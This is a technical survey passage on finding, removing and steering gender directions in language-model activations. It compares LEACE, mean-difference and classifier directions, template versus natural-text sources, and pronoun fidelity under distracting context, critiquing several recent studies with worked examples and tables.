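If u has any component perpendicular to Δμ, some permitted β has a large enough opposing component to make β·u negative. Steering toward "she" would then produce more of "he". Only a u parallel to Δμ rules this out. With Δμ = (4, 1) and classifier weights (1, 16) as before, suppose the model uses β = (1, −1). The resulting score tells the genders apart with about 77% accuracy, so it meets the assumption. Adding Δμ raises the score by 4 − 1 = 3, but adding the classifier weights lowers it by 16 − 1 = 15.

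The theorem guarantees the sign of the effect but not its size. If β is almost perpendicular to Δμ, steering along Δμ changes very little, and another direction could have a much larger effect. The theorem is therefore compatible with the tuned classifier's lead in CausalGym. It also assumes that the score is linear in h, which for a real network is at best an approximation that gets worse as the steering gets stronger.

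### Harder prompts have their own averages

Both results are guaranteed only for the sentences used to compute Δμ. On harder prompts, the female and male averages may differ in another direction.

For removal, write Δμ′ for the mean difference on the harder prompts and w = Σ⁻¹Δμ for the classifier weights on the simple ones. After LEACE, computed on the simple sentences, the gap on the harder prompts is

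Δμ′ − Δμ(w·Δμ′)/(w·Δμ).

The gap after the edit is zero only if Δμ′ is parallel to Δμ, and it can be larger than before. If Δμ′ = (2, 2) in the running example, the edit changes the gap to (−4.8, 0.3), and its length grows from 2.8 to 4.8. Projecting out Δμ would shorten the original gap to 1.5, and an orthogonal projection can never lengthen a gap. The edit that changes the simple sentences least may therefore be a worse choice than plain projection for use beyond those sentences. Roger's note on web text doesn't compare the two edits, so it doesn't show whether this happens in practice.

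Steering is different because adding a fixed vector changes a linear score by the same amount whatever the original activation. The guarantee carries over to the harder prompts if the model uses the same β on them, but the theorem doesn't support that assumption. In the EleutherAI post, Belrose cites two studies in which the mean difference was unusually robust for *reading* concepts from new kinds of text, and leaves a theoretical explanation for future work.

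### Gender that a linear edit leaves behind

Two groups can have equal averages and still differ in a way that a nonlinear classifier can detect. If a coordinate is 0 for every man, 1 for half of the women and −1 for the other half, both averages are 0, but the absolute value reveals the gender. The later layers of a language model are nonlinear and could use this difference. *LEACE* conjectures that blocking every nonlinear classifier would also destroy other information, unless one knows in detail how the data was generated.

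Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026), in *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, attempt nonlinear removal with two small neural networks. An encoder turns the activation into a code of 512 numbers, and a decoder rebuilds the activation from the code and the gender label. Training penalizes reconstruction errors and any statistical dependence between the code and gender. The decoder receives gender separately, so the code does not need to contain it. The same networks can also convert an activation to the other gender if the decoder receives the opposite label.

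On the biographies with BERT, new nonlinear classifiers recovered gender from the code with about 56% accuracy. Always guessing the more common gender would give 53.7%. Accuracy on profession was about 74%, compared with about 61% for the strongest earlier method at a similar level of erasure. Simai and colleagues report the best of five training runs for each method, so a typical run may do somewhat worse.

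They then tested conversion in Llama-2-7B, an open model from Meta. The prompt was a biography followed by a fixed phrase for the model to continue, and they edited the activation at the last position, just before the unembedding. They compared their method with three simpler edits. Mean matching shifts the activations for one gender so that their average equals the other's, activation addition adds a steering vector, and MiMiC matches the covariances as well as the averages.

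| Edit | Original gender recovered by new classifiers | Cases where the model prefers words of the new gender | Accuracy on profession |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78.1% | – | 56.2% |
| Mean matching | 93.8% | 81.4% | 56.2% |
| Activation addition | 99.3% | 92.6% | 56.2% |
| MiMiC | 89.1% | 90.2% | 54.4% |
| Encoder and decoder | 63.3% | 99.2% | 49.5% |

After mean matching, the model preferred words of the new gender in 81.4% of cases, yet new classifiers recovered the original gender more accurately from the edited activations than from the unedited ones. A likely reason is that the shift depends on the original gender. If it moves activations to places where unedited activations rarely lie, a classifier can learn to recognize the shift. Simai and colleagues did not test this explanation.

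The comparison uses mean matching, activation addition and MiMiC as conversions, and it includes neither LEACE nor a projection, so the 93.8% does not measure how much gender survives linear removal. It does show that an edit can change the preferred pronoun while the activation still contains ample evidence of the original gender. That evidence does not affect the next word if the edit is made at the last layer, but after an edit in the middle of the model, later layers could use it to undo part of the change.

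The encoder and decoder removed most of this evidence but lowered accuracy on profession by 6.7 percentage points. Their advantage in conversion also shrank when the model wrote 40 tokens. Replacing the activation at every step let reconstruction errors build up, and perplexity, which is higher when the text is less probable under the unedited model, rose from 2.28 to 8.97. Simai and colleagues therefore kept the original activation and added only the difference between the two decoded versions, one for each gender. This lowered perplexity to 2.46, but the preference for the new gender fell to 89.5%. Activation addition reached 92.6% with a perplexity of 2.36. Continuations from this difference method contained no words marking the original gender, compared with 3 for activation addition and 13 for the unedited model.

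### Directions between the classifier and the mean difference

Belrose's theorem concerns the worst case. How Δμ compares with other directions in actual models is an empirical question, and a comparison is fair only if no direction can win simply by disturbing the model more. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, built such a comparison at Fraunhofer IAIS, a German research institute. They used three instruction-tuned models, LLaMA-3.1-8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B, and computed a range of directions

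w_λ = (Σ_W + λI)⁻¹Δμ, scaled to length 1,

where Σ_W is the average covariance within the two classes and I is the identity matrix. A small λ gives a direction close to the LDA classifier, and a very large λ gives Δμ. They express λ in multiples of τ, the average within-class variance per dimension, because the scale of the activations differs enormously between models.

For each direction, they measured readout by AUROC on new examples and control by adding the direction to the activations from the last prompt token onward. They also measured how much each addition changed the next-word distribution on 200 neutral Wikipedia sentences, as an average KL divergence. They then compared steering effects at the strengths where this side effect was equal across directions, so a direction that needed a greater strength was not penalized unless it also changed predictions on unrelated text more.

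Their concepts were truthfulness, measured by how much more likely the model is to give a true answer than the best false one, and sentiment in reviews of restaurants and other businesses. At the main layer of every model, readout was best near λ = τ, with an AUROC of 0.96 to 0.98, and fell to between 0.60 and 0.89 at Δμ. Steering was most effective at λ between 10τ and 316τ, much closer to Δμ. For truthfulness, steering with the direction at λ = τ had only 21% to 64% of the effect of steering with Δμ.

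In 59 of the 60 combinations of ten depths, three models and two concepts, the best direction for steering was closer to Δμ than the best direction for readout. The exception was truthfulness at layer 4 of LLaMA, where the same direction was best for both and steering along Δμ pushed the model slightly the wrong way. The pattern is very consistent, though the combinations are not independent because neighboring layers of the same model have similar activations.

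Part of the explanation is that when inputs differ in their score along the classifier weights, Σ_W⁻¹Δμ, their activations differ on average along Δμ, not along those weights. Moving an activation along Δμ therefore imitates a change that occurs in real text. Sadeghi and Becker tested a simple version of this idea by assuming that a push affects the output only through its component along Δμ. The directions near the classifier end had cosine similarities of 0.25 to 0.46 with Δμ, and at the fixed side effect they could be pushed only 1.3 to 1.5 times as strongly as Δμ. With a similarity of 0.3 and a push 1.4 times as strong, the predicted effect is 0.3 × 1.4 = 42% of the effect of Δμ. Over the whole range of directions, these predictions correlated with the measured effects at 0.91 to 1.00.

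The predictions were too low for sentiment in LLaMA and Qwen, where some of what lies perpendicular to Δμ also steered. In all three models, an intermediate direction chosen on one half of the test data steered sentiment 27% to 56% more strongly than Δμ on the other half. However, the directions came from the first 120 words of each review, while the steering prompts contained only the first 24 words, followed by "Overall, the experience was". When Sadeghi and Becker computed the directions from the steering prompts themselves, most of the gain disappeared:

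| Model | Best intermediate direction relative to Δμ, different texts | The same, matched texts |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA | 1.31 | 1.03 |
| Qwen | 1.56 | 1.31 |
| Gemma | 1.27 | 0.99 |

With matched texts, the direction at λ = τ also had only 22% to 54% of the effect of Δμ, down from 76% to 100%. So the best direction for steering can depend on whether its source texts resemble the prompts. One possible reason is that Δμ from a full review includes differences that have no role in the shorter prompt, and dividing by the variance suppresses some of them. The control can't confirm this, because it also shortened the texts used to compute the averages.

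The wording of the prompt mattered for truthfulness too. Removing an instruction from the steering prompt and replacing a space with a line break hardly made the prompt harder, but reduced the effect of Δμ in Gemma by about two thirds, from 0.56 to 0.19. The effect fell much less in Qwen, from 0.60 to 0.51, and in LLaMA, from 0.33 to 0.25.

Classifier directions can work for steering. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues, 2026), a study of conflicting instructions, found that the direction with the best separation raised Llama-3.1-8B's compliance with the developer's instructions only from 13.2% to 15.6%, while the average of four logistic-regression directions raised it to 53.0%. The study did not test steering with the plain mean difference, Δμ, so it compares classifier directions only with each other.

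Sadeghi and Becker did not test gender, and pronouns may behave differently from truthfulness or sentiment. Their results suggest that an almost unregularized classifier is a poor source for a gender steering vector, and that a regularized direction short of Δμ may do better when the vector comes from "She took" and "He took" but has to work on longer text. The tuned classifier in CausalGym also lay between these two extremes and fits this idea, but that experiment did not hold the side effect on other text fixed. A direct test would compute w_λ from the short pairs over the whole range of λ and compare the resulting directions on indirect and longer prompts at an equal side effect.

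## Directions from templates applied to natural text and to bias tests

A gender direction derived from templates such as "She took" and "He took" may be too narrow, because natural text expresses gender in more ways. But natural sentences also differ in many other respects, so a direction derived from them may include differences in topic. Roger's results on web text and bias benchmarks were mixed, which gave reason to doubt that findings from templates would carry over. Three studies from 2025 and 2026 are relevant to these problems, although each tests a different kind of transfer.

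### Spanish and French nouns in templates and in Wikipedia

In Spanish, "luna" (moon) is feminine and "sol" (sun) is masculine. For such nouns, grammatical gender determines the form of articles and adjectives but has nothing to do with women or men. For nouns that refer to people, it usually matches the person's gender, as in "actriz" (actress), so anyone who measures gender bias in a Spanish model risks counting grammar as bias. Xiao and Li (2026), in *Estimating Grammatical Gender Directions in Contextual Embeddings under Controlled and Natural Contexts*, tried to separate the two by finding a direction for grammatical gender and projecting it out.

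The study used almost 6,000 nouns for inanimate things in each of Spanish and French, half masculine and half feminine. Each noun appeared in sentences from Wikipedia and in ten neutral templates that presented the thing as mentioned, observed or described in a text. The vectors came from the last layer of four older models, BETO, CamemBERT, mBERT and XLM-R. These models encode a text but don't continue it, so the study doesn't test effects on next-word prediction.

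To score a direction, Xiao and Li project it out and measure how far apart the masculine and feminine words still are on a separate axis for the gender of people, which they build from lists of male- and female-associated words. There are two scores:

- Noun reduction is 1 − (gap after) / (gap before), measured on nouns not used to find the direction.
- Occupation preservation is (gap after) / (gap before), measured on 100 pairs such as "actor" and "actriz".

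If the gap between masculine and feminine nouns falls from 0.10 to 0.01, noun reduction is 0.9. If the gap between the occupations falls from 0.20 to 0.16, preservation is 0.8. The main measure is the harmonic mean of reduction and preservation, which is low if either one is low. An edit that changes nothing scores 0 on this measure because its reduction is 0, even though its preservation is 1.

The paper also describes measuring both gaps along the direction that the edit removed. Xiao and Li can't have got their results this way, because every gap along a removed direction is zero, so preservation would always be 0. Measuring the gaps along the axis for the gender of people, which appears in their definition of the final score, would explain the numbers.

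Averaged over languages, models and kinds of text, the mean difference (which they call the centroid estimator) did best:

| Direction | Noun reduction | Occupation preservation | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean difference | 0.930 | 0.821 | 0.870 |
| Linear support vector machine | 0.767 | 0.795 | 0.771 |
| LDA | 0.442 | 0.869 | 0.578 |

Xiao and Li conclude that grammatical gender is better described as a shift between two populations than as a boundary between two classes. Much of the result has a simpler geometric explanation, since only deleting the mean difference closes the gap between the averages along *every* axis. If the gap in the score is a difference between averages, this deletion guarantees a perfect noun reduction on the training nouns and gives a nearly perfect one on other nouns from the same list. LDA's high preservation is less meaningful than it seems because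 LDA removed so little. The fairest comparison is between the preservation scores of the mean difference and the support vector machine, where the mean difference leads slightly, 0.821 to 0.795.

Xiao and Li also consider which text to use. They argue that natural text contaminates a noun's vector with cultural associations, such as the moon with softness and the sun with strength, and with noise from topics, ambiguous words and accidental co-occurrence. Templates cancel differences in topic because every noun appears in the same sentences, but they can't remove what a model already associates with the word "luna". The article also has to change with the noun, so a direction from templates may partly represent the neighboring "el" or "la".

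These are the scores for the plain mean difference from each kind of text:

| Language and model | Noun reduction, templates | Noun reduction, Wikipedia | Harmonic mean, templates | Harmonic mean, Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish, BETO | 0.980 | 0.966 | 0.949 | 0.939 |
| Spanish, mBERT | 0.977 | 0.970 | 0.870 | 0.884 |
| Spanish, XLM-R | 0.957 | 0.948 | 0.888 | 0.901 |
| French, CamemBERT | 0.989 | 0.982 | 0.875 | 0.837 |
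| French, mBERT | 0.968 | 0.957 | 0.855 | 0.836 |
| French, XLM-R | 0.980 | 0.964 | 0.855 | 0.860 |

Templates give the higher noun reduction in all six cases, but by at most 0.016. Their harmonic mean is higher in three cases and lower in the other three. The abstract's claim that templates yield "the purest" direction therefore holds for noun reduction but not for the harmonic mean, which Xiao and Li use to rank methods.

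They also tried giving less weight to contaminated nouns, those with a large component along the axis for the gender of people. With Wikipedia sentences in BETO, this lowered noun reduction from 0.966 to 0.831 and raised preservation only from 0.914 to 0.925. The same geometry predicts the drop in noun reduction, because a weighted mean difference no longer matches the actual gap between the averages, so deleting it leaves part of that gap.

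Xiao and Li don't say whether the nouns they scored were in templates or in Wikipedia sentences. Their result is therefore about which text gives a better estimate, and it doesn't show that a direction from templates carries over to natural text. It also doesn't show whether "She took" is a better source than web pages for the gender of people, since a moon has no pronoun stereotype for the model to use.

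### Weighting examples by the model's own answers

*Unsupervised Concept Vector Extraction for Bias Control in LLMs* (Cyberey and colleagues, November 2025) presents a method for extracting a vector for people's gender. An earlier version, *Sensing and Steering Stereotypes* (Cyberey, Ji and Evans, 2025), explains the method. Each prompt asks which gender a sentence mentions and then gives the sentence. ChatGPT wrote each sentence using words associated with one gender, and the researchers replaced explicit terms such as "woman" with neutral ones in half of the sentences.

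The model's answer takes the place of a label. Let s be the probability of female words such as "she" and "woman" as the next token, minus the probability of male words. At each layer, the method then does the following:

1. Put prompts with s above 0.05 in a female group, those with s below −0.05 in a male group, and the rest in a neutral group.
2. Subtract the average neutral activation from every activation in the gendered groups.
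3. Average each gendered group, weighting each prompt by the size of s.
4. Scale both averages to length 1 and subtract the male one from the female one.

Prompts on which the model has a strong preference get more weight. Suppose the female group has two prompts, one with s = 0.9 and an activation of 6 along some coordinate, the other with s = 0.1 and an activation of 2. The plain average of the activations is 4, but the weighted average is 0.9·6 + 0.1·2 = 5.6.

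Subtracting the neutral average matters only because of the scaling in the last step. Without the scaling, the neutral average would cancel when one group's average is subtracted from the other's. The scaling makes the female and male sides count equally, even if one lies much further from neutral. Its absence could explain a flaw that Cyberey and colleagues found in the plain mean difference for Qwen-7B, where some prompts that the model considered male had a component on the female side. But they changed the weighting and the scaling together, so their comparison can't show which of them helps.

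The method is unsupervised only in that nobody labels individual sentences. The researchers still choose the lists of gendered words, and every prompt is a question about gender.

To choose a layer, they check on new prompts whether the component along the vector has the same sign as s. A wrong sign adds s² to the error, so mistakes on strongly gendered prompts count most. They use the layer with the lowest error, excluding the last 5% of layers. This avoids running the edit at every layer, but it can favor late layers. In LLaMA-2-13B, which has 40 layers, the chosen vector comes from the last layer allowed, so only two layers remain to process the edit.

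They then project the vector out at every token position in that layer and measure the root mean square of s, which they call the bias score, before and after. The table gives the correlation between s and the component along the vector before the edit.

| Model | Bias score before | Correlation, mean difference | Correlation, weighted | Bias score after, mean difference | Bias score after, weighted |
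|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-13B | 0.49 | 0.81 | 0.85 | 0.28 | 0.16 |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 0.65 | 0.84 | 0.98 | 0.60 | 0.32 |
| Ministral-8B | 0.50 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.07 |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 0.65 | 0.89 | 0.98 | 0.08 | 0.02 |
| Qwen-1.8B | 0.53 | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| Qwen-7B | 0.51 | 0.69 | 0.88 | 0.32 | 0.12 |
| Granite-3.1-8B | 0.63 | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.27 | 0.24 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 0.63 | 0.88 | 0.90 | 0.47 | 0.37 |

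The weighted vector has the higher correlation in six models and ties in two. This is partly by construction, because the weights are the same scores that the correlation uses. The bias score after the edit is better evidence. It is lower with the weighted vector in six models, equal in one and slightly higher in Ministral-8B.

The name "bias score" is misleading, however, because the score also rises when a sentence mentions a woman and the model correctly answers "female". A fall from 0.65 to 0.02 means that Mistral-Nemo-12B has almost stopped distinguishing the genders on these prompts, whether it had based the distinction on stereotypes or on a correct reading of the sentence.

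Cyberey and colleagues regard the correlation as a good indicator of how well the edit works, but comparing models gives this view mixed support. In Qwen-1.8B, the component along the weighted vector correlates with s at 0.88, and about a quarter of the bias score remains after the projection. In LLaMA-3.1-8B, the correlation is higher, at 0.98, but about half of the bias score remains, so even a readout fitted to the model's own output doesn't guarantee control over that output.

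They tested transfer on two other tasks, mainly in Qwen-1.8B. The first was Winogenerated, a set of sentences with a missing pronoun, such as one in which a surgeon assures a patient that "__ would do the best possible job". On 1,200 of these, projecting out the vector made neutral pronouns the most likely on average and left "he" and "she" with similar, lower probabilities. Setting the component along the vector to a positive value favored female pronouns, and a negative value favored male ones. The vector could therefore shift pronouns toward either gender on a task with a different format, where most of the gender information comes from occupational stereotypes.

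In the second task, the model answered questions about a named person's job in a given industry. Before the edit, the largest differences between feminine and masculine names were for "software engineer" and "product manager" in technology and for "nurse" and "doctor" in healthcare. The projection substantially reduced the gap for most of the common titles. It also made "healthcare professional" a more frequent answer for masculine names.

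This is more encouraging than Roger's result on bias benchmarks, though the models and tests differ. Cyberey and colleagues don't report what remained as a fraction of the original effect, and they call for more rigorous tests of transfer. These tasks also give limited evidence about the weighting because they used Qwen-1.8B, the model in which the weighted vector and the mean difference came from the same layer and had the same correlation and bias score. The plain mean difference might have transferred just as well.

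### First names whose gender shifts with an occupation

The job questions contained no gendered words apart from the names, yet the component along the vector was positive for feminine names, negative for masculine ones and closest to zero for neutral ones. *On the Mutual Influence of Gender and Occupation in LLM Representations* (An, Baumler and colleagues, 2025) examined this kind of readout in more detail in four models with 3.8 to 8 billion parameters.

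They derived their direction from natural sentences, using nine pairs of gendered words such as "she" and "he". For each word, they found 3,000 Wikipedia sentences and copied each one, replacing the word with the other in its pair. They averaged each word's vectors over the resulting 6,000 contexts, centered each pair on its midpoint, and used the first principal component as the direction. This component accounted for 32% to 42% of the variance, compared with 18% for pairs of random words in LLaMA-3.1-8B.

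None of the pairs contained a first name, so classifying names tests whether the gender direction transfers. An and colleagues put 470 names into the same Wikipedia sentences and trained classifiers to predict whether most people with each name in US records are women. In LLaMA-3.1-8B, logistic regression was right 75.5% of the time with the whole vector and 75.2% with only the component along the gender direction. In OLMo-7B, the component alone did better, at 80.6% against 76.6% for the whole vector, probably because about 330 training names are too few to fit thousands of weights well. In Mistral-7B, however, accuracy fell from 74.0% with the whole vector to 67.8% with the component alone.

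They also asked each model directly whether a person with the name was male or female. The answers followed the records closely, with correlations of 0.87 in LLaMA-3.1-8B and 0.91 in Mistral-7B. The component along the direction correlated with those answers at only 0.60 in LLaMA and 0.42 in Mistral. A linear fit on the component therefore accounts for about 35% of the variation in LLaMA's answers and 18% in Mistral's (the squared correlations). So these models contain more information about a name's gender than this direction captures.

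An and colleagues tested whether context changes the component by measuring it at both mentions of the name in prompts like "Jody is a nurse. Is Jody male or female?" The occupation can affect only the second mention, because the first comes before it. Repeating the name might also change the vectors, so they included a version with "person" in place of the occupation.

Of the 28 occupations, those with more women moved the second mention of a name toward the female side and raised the probability of "female", while those with more men did the opposite. For example, "nurse" made Jody more feminine and "comedian" made Jody more masculine. Ambiguous names shifted more than strongly gendered ones, although in OLMo-7B the occupation could also override the gender the model associated with a strongly gendered name.

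The model may update its prediction of Jody's gender, with the direction representing the current prediction. The matching change in the answer supports this explanation. Alternatively, the direction may contain some information about occupations themselves, which would move the component even if the prediction stayed the same. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations because the researchers observed the component without editing it. In either case, setting the component to a fixed value at the second "Jody" would remove the contributions of both the occupation and the name.

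### Do the projections predict occupational bias?

An and colleagues then asked the reverse question of whether a name's gender affects which occupation the model predicts. They took 270 real biographies for each of the 28 occupations, with names and gendered pronouns removed, and inserted each of the 470 names into every biography, which made about 3.6 million prompts per model. One biography, correctly labeled "pastor", described someone who writes daily devotions for sports fans. LLaMA-3.1-8B answered "pastor" when the name was Luis but "journalist" when it was Alejandra.

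For each occupation they computed two correlations over the names. The bias coefficient relates the share of women among people with a name to how often the model correctly identifies the occupation. The internal coefficient relates the component along the gender direction, at the last mention of the name, to the probability of the correct occupation. If the component tracks the bias, the two should agree. In LLaMA-3.1-8B they sometimes did:

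| Occupation | Bias coefficient | Internal coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| Dietitian | 0.68 | 0.28 |
| Nurse | 0.66 | 0.12 |
| Professor | 0.04 | −0.50 |
| Accountant | −0.10 | −0.42 |
| Surgeon | −0.25 | 0.16 |
| Pastor | −0.55 | −0.65 |

For nurses, the model was clearly more accurate with feminine names, but the component hardly reflected this. For accountants, the component suggested a bias toward masculine names that barely appeared in the predictions. This can happen if a feminine name lowers the probability of "accountant" without another occupation overtaking it, because accuracy depends only on the top answer. For surgeons, the two coefficients had opposite signs.

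Over all 28 occupations, the rank correlation between the two coefficients was 0.61 in LLaMA-3.1-8B and 0.76 in Mistral-7B. Even in Mistral, the two differed widely for "pastor", with a bias coefficient of −0.70 and an internal coefficient of only −0.18. The component helped rank occupations by their bias, but it only weakly predicted which names would make the model more confident in the right answer. An and colleagues conclude that detecting bias reliably with such representations remains difficult.

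The correlations also don't show whether the direction helps cause the bias, because they were measured without any edits. One could test this by giving "Alejandra" the component along the direction that "Luis" has in the devotions biography and checking whether "journalist" changes to "pastor".

"Transfer" therefore means something different in each study. Xiao and Li study how to estimate a direction, and templates have at most a slight advantage there, for a kind of gender that isn't about people. An and colleagues found a readout that carries over from pronouns to names but changes with the occupation. Only Cyberey and colleagues edited a model on tasks unlike the source of the vector. Their evidence for control comes mainly from one small model and from prompts with little text between the cue and the answer.

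## How distracting context changes the pronoun a model chooses

Controlled prompts for testing gender directions rarely mention a second person with a different pronoun. Adding such a person can change which pronoun the model chooses, even without any edit. If a swap then fails to produce "she", the direction may still represent gender correctly, and the model may have matched the pronoun to the wrong person.

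In an invented example, the log-odds of "she" over "he" are +3 after a sentence about a female technician and −3 after the same sentence about a male one. Adding a sentence about a male customer lowers them to −0.5 and −3.5. A perfect swap then moves the second prompt from −3.5 to −0.5, so the model still prefers "he". Counting flipped pronouns would make this a failure, but Roger's success rate would be 1 because it compares the edited output with the unedited output for the paired prompt. If the added sentence instead brings both prompts to −2, his formula divides zero by zero, and the pair can't test any direction. Researchers therefore need to check the unedited model's outputs on such prompts before using them to test a direction.

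### Reusing a pronoun after a sentence about someone else

In 2024, Gautam, Bingert and colleagues introduced a task for this in *Robust Pronoun Fidelity with English LLMs*. They call it pronoun fidelity. A text introduces a person with a pronoun, may go on to talk about someone else, and then returns to the first person, for whom the model has to reuse the original pronoun. Their dataset, RUFF, contains over 5 million such texts about 60 occupations. One of them is built like this:

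- The introduction is "The accountant had just eaten a big meal so her stomach was full."
- The distractor is "The taxpayer needed coffee because their day had started very early." A second one can follow it, such as "Their sleep had been fitful."
- The task sentence is "The accountant was asked about ___ charges for preparing tax returns."

The answer is "her", since only an accountant charges for preparing tax returns. The two people who tried 600 of these texts got 99.8% right.

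Gautam and colleagues tested 37 versions of older models with up to 70 billion parameters. For most of them, they filled the blank with the grammatically correct form of each of four pronouns ("he", "she", singular "they" and the newer "xe") and treated the completed text to which the model gave the highest probability as its answer. Guessing would be right 25% of the time. Without a distractor, the best model reached 95%. A single distractor sentence lowered accuracy by 34 percentage points on average.

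Models that process text from left to right, such as GPT-2 and GPT-J, became steadily less accurate as distractors were added. With five distractors, Llama-2-70B was right only 37% of the time. Models like BERT, which can use the text on both sides of the blank, were least accurate with one distractor and partly recovered with more. MosaicBERT, a model of this type, was still right 87% of the time with five. All the distractors in a text are about the same other person, so a text with five distractors repeats the wrong pronoun five times.

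A wrong answer can be the distractor's pronoun or the model's default, which is the pronoun it prefers for that occupation without any context. Where the two differ, these two kinds of error together made up 74% to 93% of the errors. In the left-to-right models, the share of errors that copied the distractor's pronoun rose to just under 85% as distractors were added. Larger models were generally more prone to copying the distractor's pronoun than smaller ones and fell back on their default less often.

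Newer models do better, but not uniformly. *A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs* (Trinley, Alabi and colleagues, 2026) used RUFF with "he", "she" and "they" listed as options in the prompt, so guessing would be right 33% of the time. The last two columns below cover only blanks that need a subject pronoun, as in "The technician said that ___ had completed the repair".

| Model | All blanks, no distractor | All blanks, one distractor | Subject pronouns, no distractor | Subject pronouns, one distractor |
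|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 83.2% | 51.2% | 66.7% | 47.9% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 90.4% | 48.8% | 95.0% | 67.9% |
| OLMo-2-1B | 55.4% | 42.8% | 45.6% | 40.8% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 69.6% | 46.0% | 70.0% | 49.6% |
| OLMo-2-13B | 71.4% | 63.6% | 83.9% | 76.3% |
| OLMo-2-32B | 85.4% | 51.6% | 76.7% | 64.2% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 93.6% | 80.4% | 97.2% | 95.8% |
| Gemma-2-27B | 94.2% | 74.2% | 99.4% | 100.0% |
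| Qwen2.5-7B | 52.4% | 43.2% | 49.4% | 40.4% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 93.2% | 82.0% | 97.8% | 100.0% |

The average fall over all blanks is about 20 points. But Gemma-2-27B and Qwen2.5-72B made no mistakes with subject pronouns after one distractor, and all their errors came from forms like "her" and "him". The usual measure of an edit, the he–she logit difference, uses subject pronouns. The effect of distraction therefore varies between models, and one can choose models in which it hardly interferes.

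With one distractor, Llama-3.1-8B was right 97.0% of the time when the answer was "they", 33.3% when it was "he" and 24.4% when it was "she", so it probably answered "they" most of the time. The he–she logit difference doesn't change with a shift toward "they" if "he" and "she" lose probability in the same proportion.

Training in step-by-step reasoning somewhat improves how accurately models choose pronouns. *Training in Step-by-Step Formal Reasoning Improves Pronominal Reasoning in Language Models* (Gautam, 2026) compared six models with versions that DeepSeek had trained further, mainly on worked solutions in mathematics, code and logic. Accuracy rose by 31% in relative terms across six pronoun datasets, partly because the models had become better at following instructions. A single distractor still lowered accuracy. The models had at most 70 billion parameters, so the results are little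 evidence about the largest reasoning models of 2026.

### Binding, recency and stereotype

The errors suggest what the model might be doing, but several internal processes could produce the same wrong pronoun. Trinley and colleagues turned three explanations into hypotheses about the activations:

- Binding: the model stores "technician" and the stated pronoun as a unit and retrieves the pronoun when the technician comes up again.
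- Recency: the model repeats the last pronoun in the story.
- Stereotype: the model uses the pronoun it associates with technicians, whatever the text says.

They tested these with a version of DAS, the method that trains a direction so that swaps along it succeed. This version learns a rotation of the activation space and how many of the rotated coordinates to swap, so the subspace it finds may have many dimensions.

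To isolate binding, they used pairs in which recency and stereotype agree. Suppose the technician is "they" in one text and "she" in the other, the customer is "he" in both, and the model's default for technicians is "he". If they swap a subspace from the second text into the first, the answer should be "she" if the subspace carries the binding and "he" if it carries recency or stereotype. Two similar sets of 14,400 examples each isolate recency and stereotype.

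The scores below are the share of swaps that gave the pronoun predicted by the hypothesis, each on the set designed to isolate it:

| Model | Binding | Recency | Stereotype |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.58 |
| OLMo-2-1B | 0.79 | 0.89 | 0.38 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 0.75 | 0.84 | 0.69 |
| OLMo-2-13B | 0.76 | 0.78 | 0.89 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.52 | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.93 | 0.87 | 0.95 |

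Trinley and colleagues conclude that all three mechanisms coexist in these models, though the evidence is strongest for recency. The "stereotype" is whichever pronoun the model defaults to without context, and in Qwen2.5-7B that is "he" for nearly every occupation. The same model gets "he" right about 90% of the time with or without a distractor, but gets "they" right only 3.7% of the time with one, so it seems to answer "he" often regardless of context. A swap that had very little effect could therefore still score well on stereotype. In OLMo-2-1B the default is "he" for all 60 occupations, including nurses, so it reflects a general preference for "he" rather than a stereotype about jobs.

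The successful swaps are also hard to interpret because they were made at the position where the model gives its answer. If the model has already chosen "she" there, swapping that choice into the other text would also produce "she", without transferring the link between the technician and the pronoun.

A stricter check was to freeze each trained subspace and apply it to the other two sets. In Gemma-2-9B, the recency subspace scored 0.99 on the recency set, 0.12 on the binding set and 0.00 on the stereotype set. On the binding set, the binding subspace scored only 0.51, while the stereotype subspace scored 0.70. Recency separated less cleanly in some other models, but binding and stereotype generally behaved alike. Trinley and colleagues think binding and stereotype share much of one subspace because both attach a pronoun to an occupation. This fits Roger's finding that a direction learned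 from stated gender also worked on his indirect prompts.

They also looked for the attention heads involved, using 50 examples to find the heads and another 50 to test them. Switching off 11 heads that seemed to retrieve the technician's pronoun lowered accuracy from 94% to 16% in OLMo-2-1B and from 80% to 16% in OLMo-2-7B. Switching off 11 random heads had little effect. In Llama-3.1-8B, switching off 11 selected heads had no more effect than switching off random ones.

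Copying the latest pronoun involved many heads with small effects. In Qwen2.5-7B, however, switching off just one of these heads raised accuracy from 46% to 90%, which Trinley and colleagues take as a sign that the two routes compete. I don't consider this settled, because in their example for this test the technician's sentence comes last, so copying the latest pronoun already gives the right answer.

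### What "91.5–99.5% of predictions" measures

Trinley and colleagues report that the three mechanisms together explain 91.5% to 99.5% of the models' predictions. To get this figure, they took the activation at a chosen layer from one text, put it into the run on another, and recorded the resulting probabilities of "he", "she" and "they". They then fitted a small formula to these probabilities. If binding predicts the pronoun g, recency predicts r and stereotype predicts s, the score of a pronoun a is

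w_G·[a = g] + w_R(r)·[a = r] + w_S(s)·[a = s],

where each bracket is 1 if the two pronouns match and 0 otherwise. There is one weight for binding and three each for recency and stereotype, one per pronoun.

The percentages measure how similar the predicted probabilities are to the recorded ones, not how many answers were predicted correctly. Similarity is 1 minus the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is the average of the two distributions' KL divergences from their midpoint. This measure is lenient, so the similarity can be high even when the formula ranks the wrong pronoun first. For example, if the model gives "he" 60%, "she" 30% and "they" 10%, while the formula gives "he" 30%, "she" 60% and "they" 10%, the similarity is about 93%.

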